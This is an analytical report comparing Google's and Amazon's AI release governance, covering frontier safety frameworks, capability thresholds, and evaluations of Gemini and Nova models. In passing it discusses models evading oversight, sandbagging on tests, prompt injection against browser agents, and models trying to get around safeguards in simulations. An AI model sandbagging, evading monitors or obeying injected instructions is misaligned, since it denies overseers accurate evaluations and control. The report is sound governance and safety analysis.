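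## Google: separate launch reviews for models and applications

Google trains the Gemini models, sells access to them through its cloud platform, and builds them into products such as Search, Chrome and the Gemini app. Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, approves the release of models, while applications go through several separate reviews. Google has published detailed rules for severe risks but very little about the people who apply them.

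### Two kinds of launch review

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, briefly describes separate launch reviews for models and applications. The Launch Review forum, inside Google DeepMind, approves model releases. Google has many more applications than models, and the report describes no single body that approves them all. Applications go through internal systems for managing launches, central risk reviews by experts, and various forums that deal only with applications.

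The Gemini agent in the Chrome browser is a good example of why applications need their own review. It can carry out tasks on websites for a user, which exposes it to the same kind of hidden instructions as Microsoft's Cowork. Google's main safeguards are specific to the browser:

- A separate AI model checks each action the agent proposes and can veto it.
- The agent can work only with data related to its task.
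- A classifier looks for hidden instructions on every page the agent sees.
- The user must confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords.

Google also built an automated system that attacks the agent. The system starts from examples written by security researchers and uses language models to produce variations. A review of the Gemini model alone would cover little of this. Google's case study doesn't include attack success rates or the name of the forum that approved the launch.

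Google's published launch criteria are general and don't include a pass mark. Before a launch, reviewers consider whether the safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks or whether the product needs more protection. Experts then confirm that the product meets standards based on Google's AI Principles, the company's broad statement of how it intends to develop AI. Testers have more specific material, including content policies on child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information.

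Google's description of the forums also leaves out who sits on them, whether safety staff have a veto, and how often reviewers refuse or delay a release. Google gives one figure for its testing, the more than 350 exercises that a specialist red team completed in 2025. Like Microsoft's review counts, this figure measures how much work was done rather than its results.

The missing details matter more because the forum that reviews Google DeepMind's models is part of Google DeepMind. Its members are probably well placed to understand the test results, but some may also want the model released. Outsiders can't judge how Google handles that conflict without knowing who votes and whether anyone outside the division can overrule them.

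### The AGI Futures Council

Google has a more senior group for long-term questions, the AGI Futures Council. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The Council's members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

The Council advises the board and management on the opportunities and risks of AGI. Its topics include safety and security priorities, national and international standards, ambitious scientific projects, and ways to spread the benefits of AI. Google does not give it a role in approving individual releases.

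The Council could still influence launches indirectly. For example, if it recommended stronger protection for model weights, management could make that a condition of future launches. Management would presumably find it hard to ignore a recommendation from directors and senior executives, but Google's account contains no examples of the Council's advice or of what management did with it.

### Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

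Google's rules for severe risks are in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. Google DeepMind still listed 3.1 as the latest version on its safety page in July.

The framework applies to broadly capable models whose reasoning and agentic abilities come close to or exceed those of Google's other models. Google sets no computing threshold, so its own best models determine what counts as frontier. It tracks risks in four areas:

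- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation; and
- machine learning research and development (ML R&D) together with misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developers' intentions.

Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. To set one, staff work out how a model could lead to severe harm and identify the minimum abilities it would need to do so. For example, a model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

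Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, or TCLs, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the CBRN TCL if it gives the same kind of people enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing that lesser harm. For example, a model that helps a small group make a poison might reach the TCL if the likely attack would injure a few people, or the CCL if it would kill thousands. These figures are illustrative, because Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe" in deaths, injuries or money.

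| Level | Type | What puts a model at this level | Recommended security for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Tracked | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| CBRN uplift 1 | Critical | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Critical | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
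| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Critical | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | None specified |
| ML R&D acceleration 1 | Critical | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
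| ML R&D automation 1 | Critical | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Google's level 2+ is RAND's level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Level 3 may include measures to stop anyone from accessing the model weights on their own, and level 4 may include isolating the weights and strengthening data centre security.

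A model that reaches a CCL needs a safety case before external release, but one that reaches only a TCL needs just an assessment of its residual risk. Cyber and manipulation have no TCL, so Google has not defined a level for a model that could help with moderately damaging cyberattacks. Google says it may add more TCLs later.

The CCL for accelerating AI research depends on what a model "has been used" to do. Tests before release can't fully determine whether a model has reached it, because the acceleration must already have happened. Google plans to combine tests with evidence about its own research speed, reasoning that other groups are unlikely to put much more effort into using its models for this purpose than it does. That's a fair assumption for a leading AI company, but progress may take months to appear in that evidence, and Google could release a model to the public in the meantime.

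### Risk identification and the first assessment

Staff first identify which risks could be significant or severe, based on the model's abilities, its tendencies, the tools it can use and outside research. They have written scenarios for the four areas above and continue to look for others.

They then carry out what Google calls an inherent risk assessment to estimate how dangerous the model would be without extra safeguards. Its main part is a critical capability assessment, which Google does before a new frontier model's first external deployment. Staff run "early warning evaluations", which test for the specific threats in the scenarios. Like Microsoft, they try to give the model the tools and computing power it needs to perform well.

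Google's employees can use a model before this assessment is complete, because the deadline is the first external release. Google considers background checks and access limits enough to stop staff from misusing the model's dangerous abilities. It is stricter about ML R&D and misalignment, where harm could begin inside the company. If a model reaches a level in that area, the residual risk needs approval before high-risk internal uses such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research.

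Google may bring in outside experts or governments during the assessment "where appropriate". The framework doesn't require an outside test for every model.

### Alert thresholds

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, at the point where a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Staff can base the threshold on test scores, expert opinion or other evidence.

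When a model crosses an alert threshold, experts work out how close it is to the CCL and prepare a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. If they decide the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, they can raise the alert threshold instead.

There is a good reason to allow this. A set of hacking exercises might be hard when staff choose it but easy for every new model a year later. A warning that every model triggers is useless, so harder exercises would work better. The danger is that a company under pressure to release a model could keep deciding that its old exercises were too easy.

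Publishing the thresholds would make this easier to detect, but the framework doesn't include the actual scores. California's rule on publishing material changes to a framework probably wouldn't cover a change to a test score that was never in it.

### Safeguards and residual risk

Google divides its safeguards into security mitigations, which protect the model's weights, and deployment mitigations, which limit what users or the model can do. Deployment mitigations include refusal training, monitoring, identity checks and payments to people who report jailbreaks. Staff test and improve these safeguards until they believe the remaining risk is acceptable.

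For misuse, the residual risk assessment can take into account:

- how well the safeguards work;
- how likely misuse is, how bad it would be, and whether someone could get around the safeguards;
- how widely Google will release the model;
- what abilities and safeguards other public models have; and
- how often similar misuse has happened and how serious it was.

When Google assesses ML R&D and misalignment risks, it also considers the model's tendencies. A model that could evade oversight might pose little risk if there were strong evidence that it would not try to. For the TCL on stealth and situational awareness, Google can accept the risk based on such evidence, even without showing that its deployment safeguards are effective.

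Google admits that these judgements will often be partly subjective. It says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". This describes the problem realistically, but it leaves reviewers plenty of room to approve a valuable model that still poses some danger.

### The decision to accept the risk

If a model reaches no CCL or TCL, Google automatically treats its severe risk as acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to the harmful scenarios. But if the tests miss an ability, the later safeguards may never be applied.

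A model that reaches a misuse level needs effective deployment safeguards before external release. Its weights also need adequate security, even for further development inside Google. For ML R&D and misalignment, the deployment safeguards must cover high-risk internal uses as well as external ones.

Google can accept a lower security level than the one recommended in the table if it considers its existing protection adequate, for instance because that protection matches what other companies use for similar models. It can also release the weights openly if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. That exception applies even to the CCL for automating AI research, where Google warns that a stolen model could be catastrophic.

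Under the framework, an external release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk. If the model has reached a CCL, the safety case is part of that decision.

The framework doesn't identify that person or group. In its three-sentence governance section, Google says it has a comprehensive internal structure with clearly assigned responsibilities, and uses legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. Google names no committee or executive and doesn't explain where a disagreement would be escalated. For model releases, the group is most likely the Launch Review forum because it approves them, but Google doesn't say so in the framework.

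Under the framework, Google also "aims", but does not promise, to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material" risk to public safety. That information might include test results and plans for reducing the risk.

### New versions and trusted testers

Google releases many versions of its models, and a full assessment of each would be expensive. It generally treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come from the same original training run. A later version needs another critical capability assessment only if both of these are true:

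1. it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better; and
2. Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

After a round of post-training, staff compare the new version with the last fully assessed one by size, origin, types of input and scores on general benchmarks. They may also run shorter versions of the early warning evaluations.

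A version that writes slightly better summaries would probably pass without a new assessment. A version with extensive extra training in finding software flaws should probably be reassessed, especially if Google had accepted the earlier one because it was poor at cyberattacks. The framework makes the short cyber test optional, although it would matter most in this second case because general benchmarks miss specialised skills, as they do in Microsoft's screening.

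Google makes another exception for low-risk external releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers. Google can skip the critical capability assessment if the governance function judges the residual risk acceptable "even if" the model has reached a CCL or TCL. If the model has reached a CCL, reviewers also need a safety case.

This is a sensible way to let outside experts find problems early. A model shared with ten security specialists under contract is less risky than one available to millions of anonymous users. But Google doesn't set a maximum number of testers or define who counts as trusted, and even a small group could leak a serious attack method.

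### Counting other companies' weaker safeguards

The most debatable part of Google's residual risk assessment is the comparison with other public models, which Microsoft also allows. If another company's model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release is less likely to add much risk.

As at Microsoft, the rationale is that withholding help people can easily get elsewhere protects nobody. It would also deprive honest users of Gemini's benefits. Google similarly argues that its stronger security measures have limited social value unless the rest of the industry adopts them.

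The comparison with rival models is only one factor among several, and in Google's example the other model has weaker safeguards than Gemini, so Google would still need stronger safeguards than that rival. The CCLs use a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. A rival's release can therefore make Google more willing to accept a risk without changing whether Gemini has reached the CCL.

The argument against it is that companies can use one another's releases to justify their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a major attack is 1%, that releasing either of two models would raise it to 3%, and that releasing both would raise it to 3.2%. Each company, taking the other's release as given, sees an increase of only 0.2 percentage points. Both can call that acceptable, although together they have more than tripled the risk. The same reasoning applies whenever two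 models provide similar help.

Google would also have to judge a rival's model accurately from the outside. Gemini and the rival model may have similar test scores but differ in price, ease of use or how well they help with the part of an attack where people usually get stuck. Because Gemini is built into widely used products, its abilities could also reach people who would never have looked for the rival model.

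The argument is strongest for models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall every copy. It is much weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer could improve the safeguards at any time, or a government could restrict access, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Google says it may update its risk assessments after release, but it doesn't specifically promise to do so when a rival model becomes safer or unavailable. Google could reasonably fix this by recording which outside models a decision relied on and reviewing the decision whenever one of them changes.

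Google doesn't list this comparison as a factor in the residual risk assessment for ML R&D and misalignment. That makes sense, since a model that undermines control inside Google is just as dangerous even if another company's model does the same there.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the cyber alert

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 under the previous version of the framework. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered CBRN, cybersecurity, ML R&D and harmful manipulation, and included an exploratory assessment of misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute had early access to the model, and outside groups including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode assessed it.

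Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the critical capability level (CCL). Google kept its cyberattack safeguards in place and judged the model safe to deploy. Under the framework, an alert should lead to closer examination but does not by itself block a release.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, reports that the model had stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro. Like Gemini 3 Pro, it passed the alert threshold but remained below the CCL. The underlying scores are much more useful than these verdicts, because a reader who saw only the verdicts would not know that the newer model was closer to the CCL.

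### Gemini 4 Argon's staged release

Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would withhold the model from the public for the time being and give access only to a limited group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On October 13, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced wider access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

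According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), staff assessed the model against the CCLs for CBRN, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and against the CBRN TCL. They also checked whether the model recognised the CBRN tests and deliberately performed badly. This check is useful because a low score means little if the model was hiding what it could do. Independent testers took part in all three areas.

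The assessment also covered loss of control, including the CCLs for AI research and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but found that AI was starting to automate some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Those two findings are compatible. If AI writes experimental code in an hour instead of a week, but researchers still wait a month for computing time and then interpret the results themselves, the whole project speeds up only modestly. The gain could become much larger once AI takes over the remaining slow steps. Measuring the whole research process is therefore more informative for this CCL than testing coding alone.

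Google tested Argon's misuse safeguards separately from its abilities. For cyber and CBRN risks, staff examined how much harmful material the safeguards covered and how well they withstood jailbreaks. Google also set up a trusted access scheme called the Fairwind Program. Companies generally use these schemes to give vetted people, such as security researchers, access to abilities they restrict for everyone else.

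Although limited, the September release was an external deployment under the framework, so Google had to either finish its critical capability assessment first or decide that the release was small and safe enough for the trusted tester exception. The safety report is dated October, so the public could not have used it to check that decision when Google announced the release.

### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

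The timing of these documents had already caused a dispute in 2025. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at the Seoul summit. At Seoul, Google had agreed to disclose its models' abilities and limits and to be open about its risk assessments.

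A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release, including with "assurance evaluations", and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". Google had first given Fortune that answer on April 2. The dispute was therefore about disclosure, since outsiders were already using the model but couldn't see the test results.

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, about three weeks after the model's release. An AI governance expert called the card meager and worrisome. In the card, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, with the next one coming after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", including one soon.

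The critic's main objection to this policy, Fortune reported, was that Google might stop publishing separate results for later versions adapted to tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, even though these can behave very differently from the original model. The policy saves repeated work when a new version changes little, but the main report can become a poor guide to the models people actually use.

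Google has since documented its most prominent releases more promptly. It published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and a separate frontier safety report to accompany the launch. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it includes more essential information than earlier cards. Argon's card is dated the day of its public release.

Model cards for smaller updates still rely on earlier documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 Gemini cards dated between those for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, including several for image and audio models. One of them, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the rules on acceptable use and for more about the model's limitations.

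The same question arose with Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google introduced on October 28 as its strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). On November 23, the list of model cards had no separate entry for it. Google may have published its safety information elsewhere or treated Carbon as part of the Argon family. But an earlier report is least reliable for a later model that is stronger and has better cyber skills. If California's SB 53 covers Carbon, Google also had to publish a transparency report by launch day, a requirement that didn't exist in 2025.

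## Amazon: capability tests and a senior go/no-go decision

Amazon trains its own AI models, mostly under the name Nova, and rents them to customers through Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division. It also builds AI into products such as the Alexa voice assistant. Amazon's rules for severe risks are shorter than Google's or Microsoft's, but they specify which executives must be told about a dangerous test result. The company has also published two detailed evaluations of Nova models, so outsiders can compare the rules with what its staff did.

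### The version in force

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris, to meet the promises it had made in Seoul. It said it would review the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary. No newer version appears to be public, and an evaluation Amazon published in January 2026 still relies on the 2025 version, so that version is probably still in force in December 2026.

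Amazon may have reviewed the framework and decided not to change it, which its promise allows. But it didn't promise to announce the result of each review, so outsiders can't tell whether one took place. In September 2026 the company publicly called for "rigorous testing" of AI (Deccan Chronicle, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026), but it apparently didn't revise its own testing rules.

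Amazon's framework now looks dated because it has no threshold for harmful manipulation or for losing control of a model, risks that Microsoft and Google both track. Amazon would probably have to add loss of control if it trained a model large enough for California's SB 53 to apply. It has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which covers manipulation, so the AI Office may have a fuller, unpublished version of the framework.

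### The three thresholds

Amazon sets one "Critical Capability Threshold" in each of three areas:

- **CBRN weapons.** The model can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
- **Offensive cyber operations.** The model would enable someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate the work of exploiting them.
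- **Automated AI research and development.** The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks, for example by speeding up work on weapons or cyberattacks.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the model must also provide "material uplift", which means substantial help beyond what people can get from published research or existing tools.

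A model can be dangerous without meeting Amazon's thresholds. A model that helped a trained virologist make a pathogen deadlier would not clearly reach the weapons threshold, which concerns non-experts. Microsoft would rate such help high or critical. A model that did 90% of the work of AI research would stay below Amazon's third threshold, even if it made progress several times faster. Google has a separate level for models that accelerate AI research.

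The baseline for uplift is also unclear. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool but doesn't say whether other companies' AI models count. If they do, the threshold rises each time a rival releases a stronger model, a problem that Google's fixed baseline avoids.

Amazon's framework has no lower warning level like Google's alert thresholds, so a model can come very close to a threshold without triggering any further duty. The framework also doesn't define a "frontier model" by computing power or test scores, so Amazon decides which of its models need these tests. It covers only models Amazon developed, not those that other companies offer on Bedrock.

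### Two rounds of testing

The first round is "maximal capability evaluations", which test the limits of what a model can do in the three areas. Staff use automated benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies. Amazon acknowledges that a single test will rarely show whether a model has reached a threshold, but it doesn't publish what scores would count as reaching one.

If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safety measures, such as removing risky training data and filtering prompts and answers. It also adds security measures to protect the model's weights and the filters.

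The second round, the "safeguards evaluation", tests whether these protections work. If they don't reduce the risk enough, Amazon promises not to deploy the model until it has added more protections. The framework's example of success is "preventing reliable elicitation" of the ability by malicious actors. It doesn't define "reliable", which matters because an attacker can keep trying. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

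Amazon tests a model from training until release, and again before any major update that could meaningfully increase the deployed model's abilities. But the framework only stops deployment, so staff could continue to train a model that had crossed a threshold, or use it internally, while they worked on safeguards. This is weaker than Microsoft's promise to pause development as well. The difference matters most for automated AI research, where internal use is itself a risk.

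### Who makes the decision

Under Amazon's framework, approval works as follows:

1. Every frontier model goes through both kinds of evaluation, and Amazon reviews the results in its launch process.
2. If a result exceeds a threshold, the testing team reports it to senior leadership. The report goes to the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel.
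3. Senior leadership reviews the plan for safeguards and the methods for checking them, and must approve the safeguards before deployment.
4. Senior leadership also reviews the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision".

Amazon says more about who decides than Google, which doesn't identify its decision-makers. But Amazon's framework is clearer about who receives the report than about who makes the decision. "Senior leadership" could mean the three recipients or a larger group.

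One of the three leads the team that built the model. This executive varies by model because Amazon develops models both in AWS and in a unit devoted to AGI, as Deccan Chronicle reported. It helps to include this person because, if testers find a week before launch that a model can guide a novice towards a chemical weapon, the head of development can postpone the launch and move engineers onto safeguards. But the same executive is presumably responsible for delivering the model on time, and so has a reason to prefer the more reassuring reading of an uncertain result.

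The Chief Security Officer and legal counsel have less at stake in a particular launch, so their presence is a real check, though it would be stronger if the framework gave either of them a veto. The framework has no rule for what happens if the Chief Security Officer objects but the head of development wants to go ahead, and no way for the testers to appeal to the chief executive or the board. Neither the Chief Security Officer nor legal counsel is required to have expertise in biological weapons, so they may depend on the testing team to explain the results.

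The testers' earlier judgement may matter more than any of this, because the report to senior leadership is compulsory only if they conclude that a model has exceeded a threshold. The framework doesn't require the testers to be independent of the developers. Staff from a group called Amazon Nova Responsible AI wrote both published evaluations, and the group's name suggests that it works closely with the people who build Nova.

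Amazon concluded that both models were below every threshold, so the rule about reporting to senior leadership didn't apply. The framework names no approver for models below the thresholds.

### Nova Premier

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) presents the first full evaluation under the framework. It compares Nova Premier, Amazon's most capable model at the time, with an earlier model, Nova Pro.

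**Weapons.** On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, Nova Premier answered 84% correctly in biology and 66% in chemistry, only two or three percentage points better than Nova Pro. It improved more on practical laboratory work. When asked to correct an error in a written procedure, it chose the right fix 48% of the time, compared with 34% for Nova Pro. In a harder version without answer choices, it scored 23%, compared with Nova Pro's 10%.

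An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, then put 120 questions to the model, half about synthetic biology and half about microbiology and ways of delivering a biological agent. Three experts scored each answer without seeing each other's scores. The model refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it definitely should not answer. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

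Nemesys concluded that the model routinely displayed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to breach the threshold for biological threats. Amazon summarized the external reviews more reassuringly, saying that the reviewers agreed the model was safe to release. Both statements can be true. Amazon had no intermediate level for a model with some of the abilities needed to breach the threshold, so it treated the result as a pass.

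The exercise was also narrower than the threshold because it covered only biology. The evaluation describes no similar expert exercise for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon lists uplift studies among its methods, but the experts only graded the model's answers, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift directly.

**Cyberattacks.** Staff gave Nova Premier 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The model showed more knowledge of security than Nova Pro but solved no more of the challenges. Amazon's security teams also tried to use Nova Premier to write malware that would escape detection, and to find flaws in old versions of open-source software that developers fixed in later versions. They concluded that the model was below the threshold but published no scores for this work.

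The first round is meant to find the outer limit of the model's ability, but at least some of these tests ran with the safeguards switched on. In one challenge, the model planned a workable attack, but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the final code. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the model left several cryptography puzzles unfinished probably because of its safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. If they are right, the low score partly reflects the safeguards and can't establish the limit of the model's ability.

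**AI research.** Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks. In one, the tested model had to repair a language model with a deliberately corrupted part. It worked out much of the damaged model's structure from error messages but submitted a version that crashed. In another, it rebuilt a model using only a short list of permitted operations, and its solution ran but did no better than the starting point.

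METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the records of six tasks, rescored Nova Premier's work, and found that every solution either failed or was materially worse than the reference answer. It judged that better prompting or modest extra training was unlikely to change the result. This is the best-supported of the three verdicts, because a model that makes ordinary engineering mistakes on single tasks is far from able to automate a whole research programme. METR knew Amazon's framework well, having given the company feedback on it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Amazon among twelve companies that have published a frontier AI safety policy.

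METR also noticed that filters were active during simulations in which several copies of the model cooperated or competed. It advised Amazon to repeat some tests with the safeguards off to rule out "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability.

In those simulations, other AI models acting as judges flagged the newer model's behaviour for review in 56% of scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. The judges checked for behaviour such as unsafe tool use and attempts to get around safeguards. Amazon attributes the increase to the newer model's more complex interactions and says that none of the behaviour crossed a threshold. That is easy to believe, because the thresholds concern help with weapons, hacking and research automation, and a model could often ignore its limits without crossing any of them.

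Amazon released Nova Premier because it judged the model more capable than Nova Pro but still below every threshold. The evidence supports that judgment well for AI research and less well for cyberattacks. The published results don't make clear how far the model was from the biology threshold.

### Nova 2.0 Lite

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of evaluation for a newer reasoning model. The paper came out on January 27, 2026, when the model was already generally available. The thresholds were the same, but the tests with people were much larger. The table gives the main automated scores for the three models.

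| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting laboratory procedures, multiple choice | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Correcting laboratory procedures, open-ended | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Hacking challenges, without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
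| Hacking challenges, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

The virology score deserves more attention than Amazon gives it. Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite both beat the average expert virologist, who scores 22.1% on this test even with internet access. The weapons threshold refers to "expert-level" instruction, and the models seem to have reached that standard on at least one relevant test. A good score doesn't mean that a novice could use the model to make a virus, because that also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

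Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants and concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the overall threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, but found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. The model improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for related topics.

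This is the clearest published case of an outside test changing Amazon's safeguards, and Amazon made the change even though its framework didn't require it. However, the account doesn't give the size of the uplift, explain how Nemesys divided or scored the participants, or report any new test of the improved filters.

Amazon also doesn't explain how "meaningful" uplift differs from the "material" uplift in its threshold, yet it concludes that the model does not enable material uplift for weaponisation. The threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so enough help with a radiological weapon alone would cross it. The verdict may still be right, because better planning is not the same as reliably producing and deploying a weapon.

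**Cyberattacks.** Without guidance, the model solved four of 40 hacking challenges, up from one. Amazon calls this a 7.5% improvement, meaning 7.5 percentage points. Most of the progress came on easy challenges, and the model still struggled to turn its analysis into a working attack.

Security staff also tested the model on Hack The Box, a platform with realistic computer networks to attack. They first let the model work alone, then gave it extra information where it had failed, and finally had people work alongside it. They found a marginal improvement in cloud security tasks, within 10% of a human baseline, and concluded that the model gave moderately skilled attackers no material help in finding and exploiting new flaws. Testing people and the model together fits the wording of the threshold better than a benchmark does, but Amazon doesn't say how many people took part.

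**AI research.** The model again failed at several parts of the RE-Bench tasks. On one, it spent its time designing model architectures and never trained them. This time Amazon quoted METR's conclusion directly, which makes its basis clearer. METR concluded, mainly from records and scores Amazon supplied, that the model was below the threshold. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out severe "under-elicitation", meaning tests that fail to bring out a model's real ability.

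METR therefore checked Amazon's tests but didn't run its own. The evaluation doesn't say whether Amazon followed METR's recommendation to test without safeguards, and it includes no results from the multi-agent simulations that had often flagged Nova Premier.

A customised version of Nova 2.0 Lite also runs Nova Act, Amazon's service for building agents that use websites. Amazon calls its evaluation "indicative" of that version too. This is probably fair for knowledge of weapons, but the evaluation is a poorer guide to how an agent behaves when a website contains hidden instructions, a risk that none of the three thresholds covers.

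### Ergo and open weights

Krishna and colleagues said Amazon would publish safety reports for other Nova models as they became generally available. In July 2026, however, Amazon began winding down most of its flagship Nova models, including Premier, to focus on a new frontier effort, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026), which cited Business Insider.

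On December 1, Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long tasks, and released its weights for anyone to download. Amazon reports that Ergo scores 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark of scientific work, Ergo scores 21.3%, while the other two models each score more than 60%.

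The framework is poorly suited to an open-weight model like Ergo. It doesn't discuss open weights, and several of its safeguards depend on Amazon running the model. People who download Ergo can run it without Amazon's filters and train it further to weaken its refusals. Protecting the weights from theft also serves no purpose once anyone can download them.

For an open model, the release decision depends almost entirely on the first round of testing. The framework permits release if the model's full ability is below the thresholds, and few of the listed safeguards would help if it is above them. Tests run with filters active, like some of those on Nova Premier, are inadequate for that decision because the filters can make a model look less capable than its users will find it. The verdict on Nova 2.0 Lite is also little help, since Ergo is a different model built for long, autonomous work.

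### Rules for ordinary AI products

Most of Amazon's AI products raise more everyday risks, which come under its responsible AI framework. Amazon organises this work around eight dimensions:

- **Fairness** concerns a system's effects on different groups of people.
- **Explainability** means that people can understand and assess its outputs.
- **Privacy and security** cover how Amazon obtains, uses and protects data and models.
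- **Safety** means preventing harmful output and misuse.
- **Controllability** means having ways to monitor and steer the system.
- **Veracity and robustness** mean getting correct outputs, even from unexpected or hostile inputs.
- **Governance** covers good practice among everyone who supplies or deploys the system.
- **Transparency** means giving people enough information to decide whether and how to use it.

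The dimensions are subjects to consider, with no pass marks. They can also conflict. For example, a company may need to collect data on applicants' ethnicity to check whether a hiring program is fair, which makes privacy harder to protect. Amazon's list doesn't rank them by priority.

AWS AI Service Cards are the main public documents about individual services. A card usually describes what a service is for, where it works poorly, how Amazon designed and tested it with the eight dimensions in mind, and how customers can get good results. The card for a face-matching service, for example, covers issues such as poor lighting and differences in accuracy between groups. Amazon also names service cards as a place to publish information about its frontier safety tests.

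The cards describe a finished product to help customers choose a service. They aren't records of its review, so readers can't expect to learn from them who approved the release, what reviewers objected to or what they made the team change.

Amazon has made one firm rule public: all software and AI projects, not only frontier models, must pass "a full security and safety review" by a central security team before release. The framework mentions this rule in an appendix on security, alongside attempts to break into systems and rewards for people who report flaws, so the review probably concentrates on security. It is unclear whether the reviewers would stop a secure but biased hiring program.

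Other statements commit Amazon to less. Its *Generative AI Development Disclosure* says that testing "may include" human and automated evaluation, industry benchmarks and simulations of real use, with periodic assessments "as appropriate for the service". In a report to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, Amazon says it uses independent outside experts "where appropriate". This flexibility makes sense because Amazon's services range from transcription to coding agents, but outsiders can't tell from these statements which tests a particular service had to pass. Amazon also seems not to have published criteria, comparable to Microsoft's for sensitive uses, that would show when an ordinary product needs a closer look.

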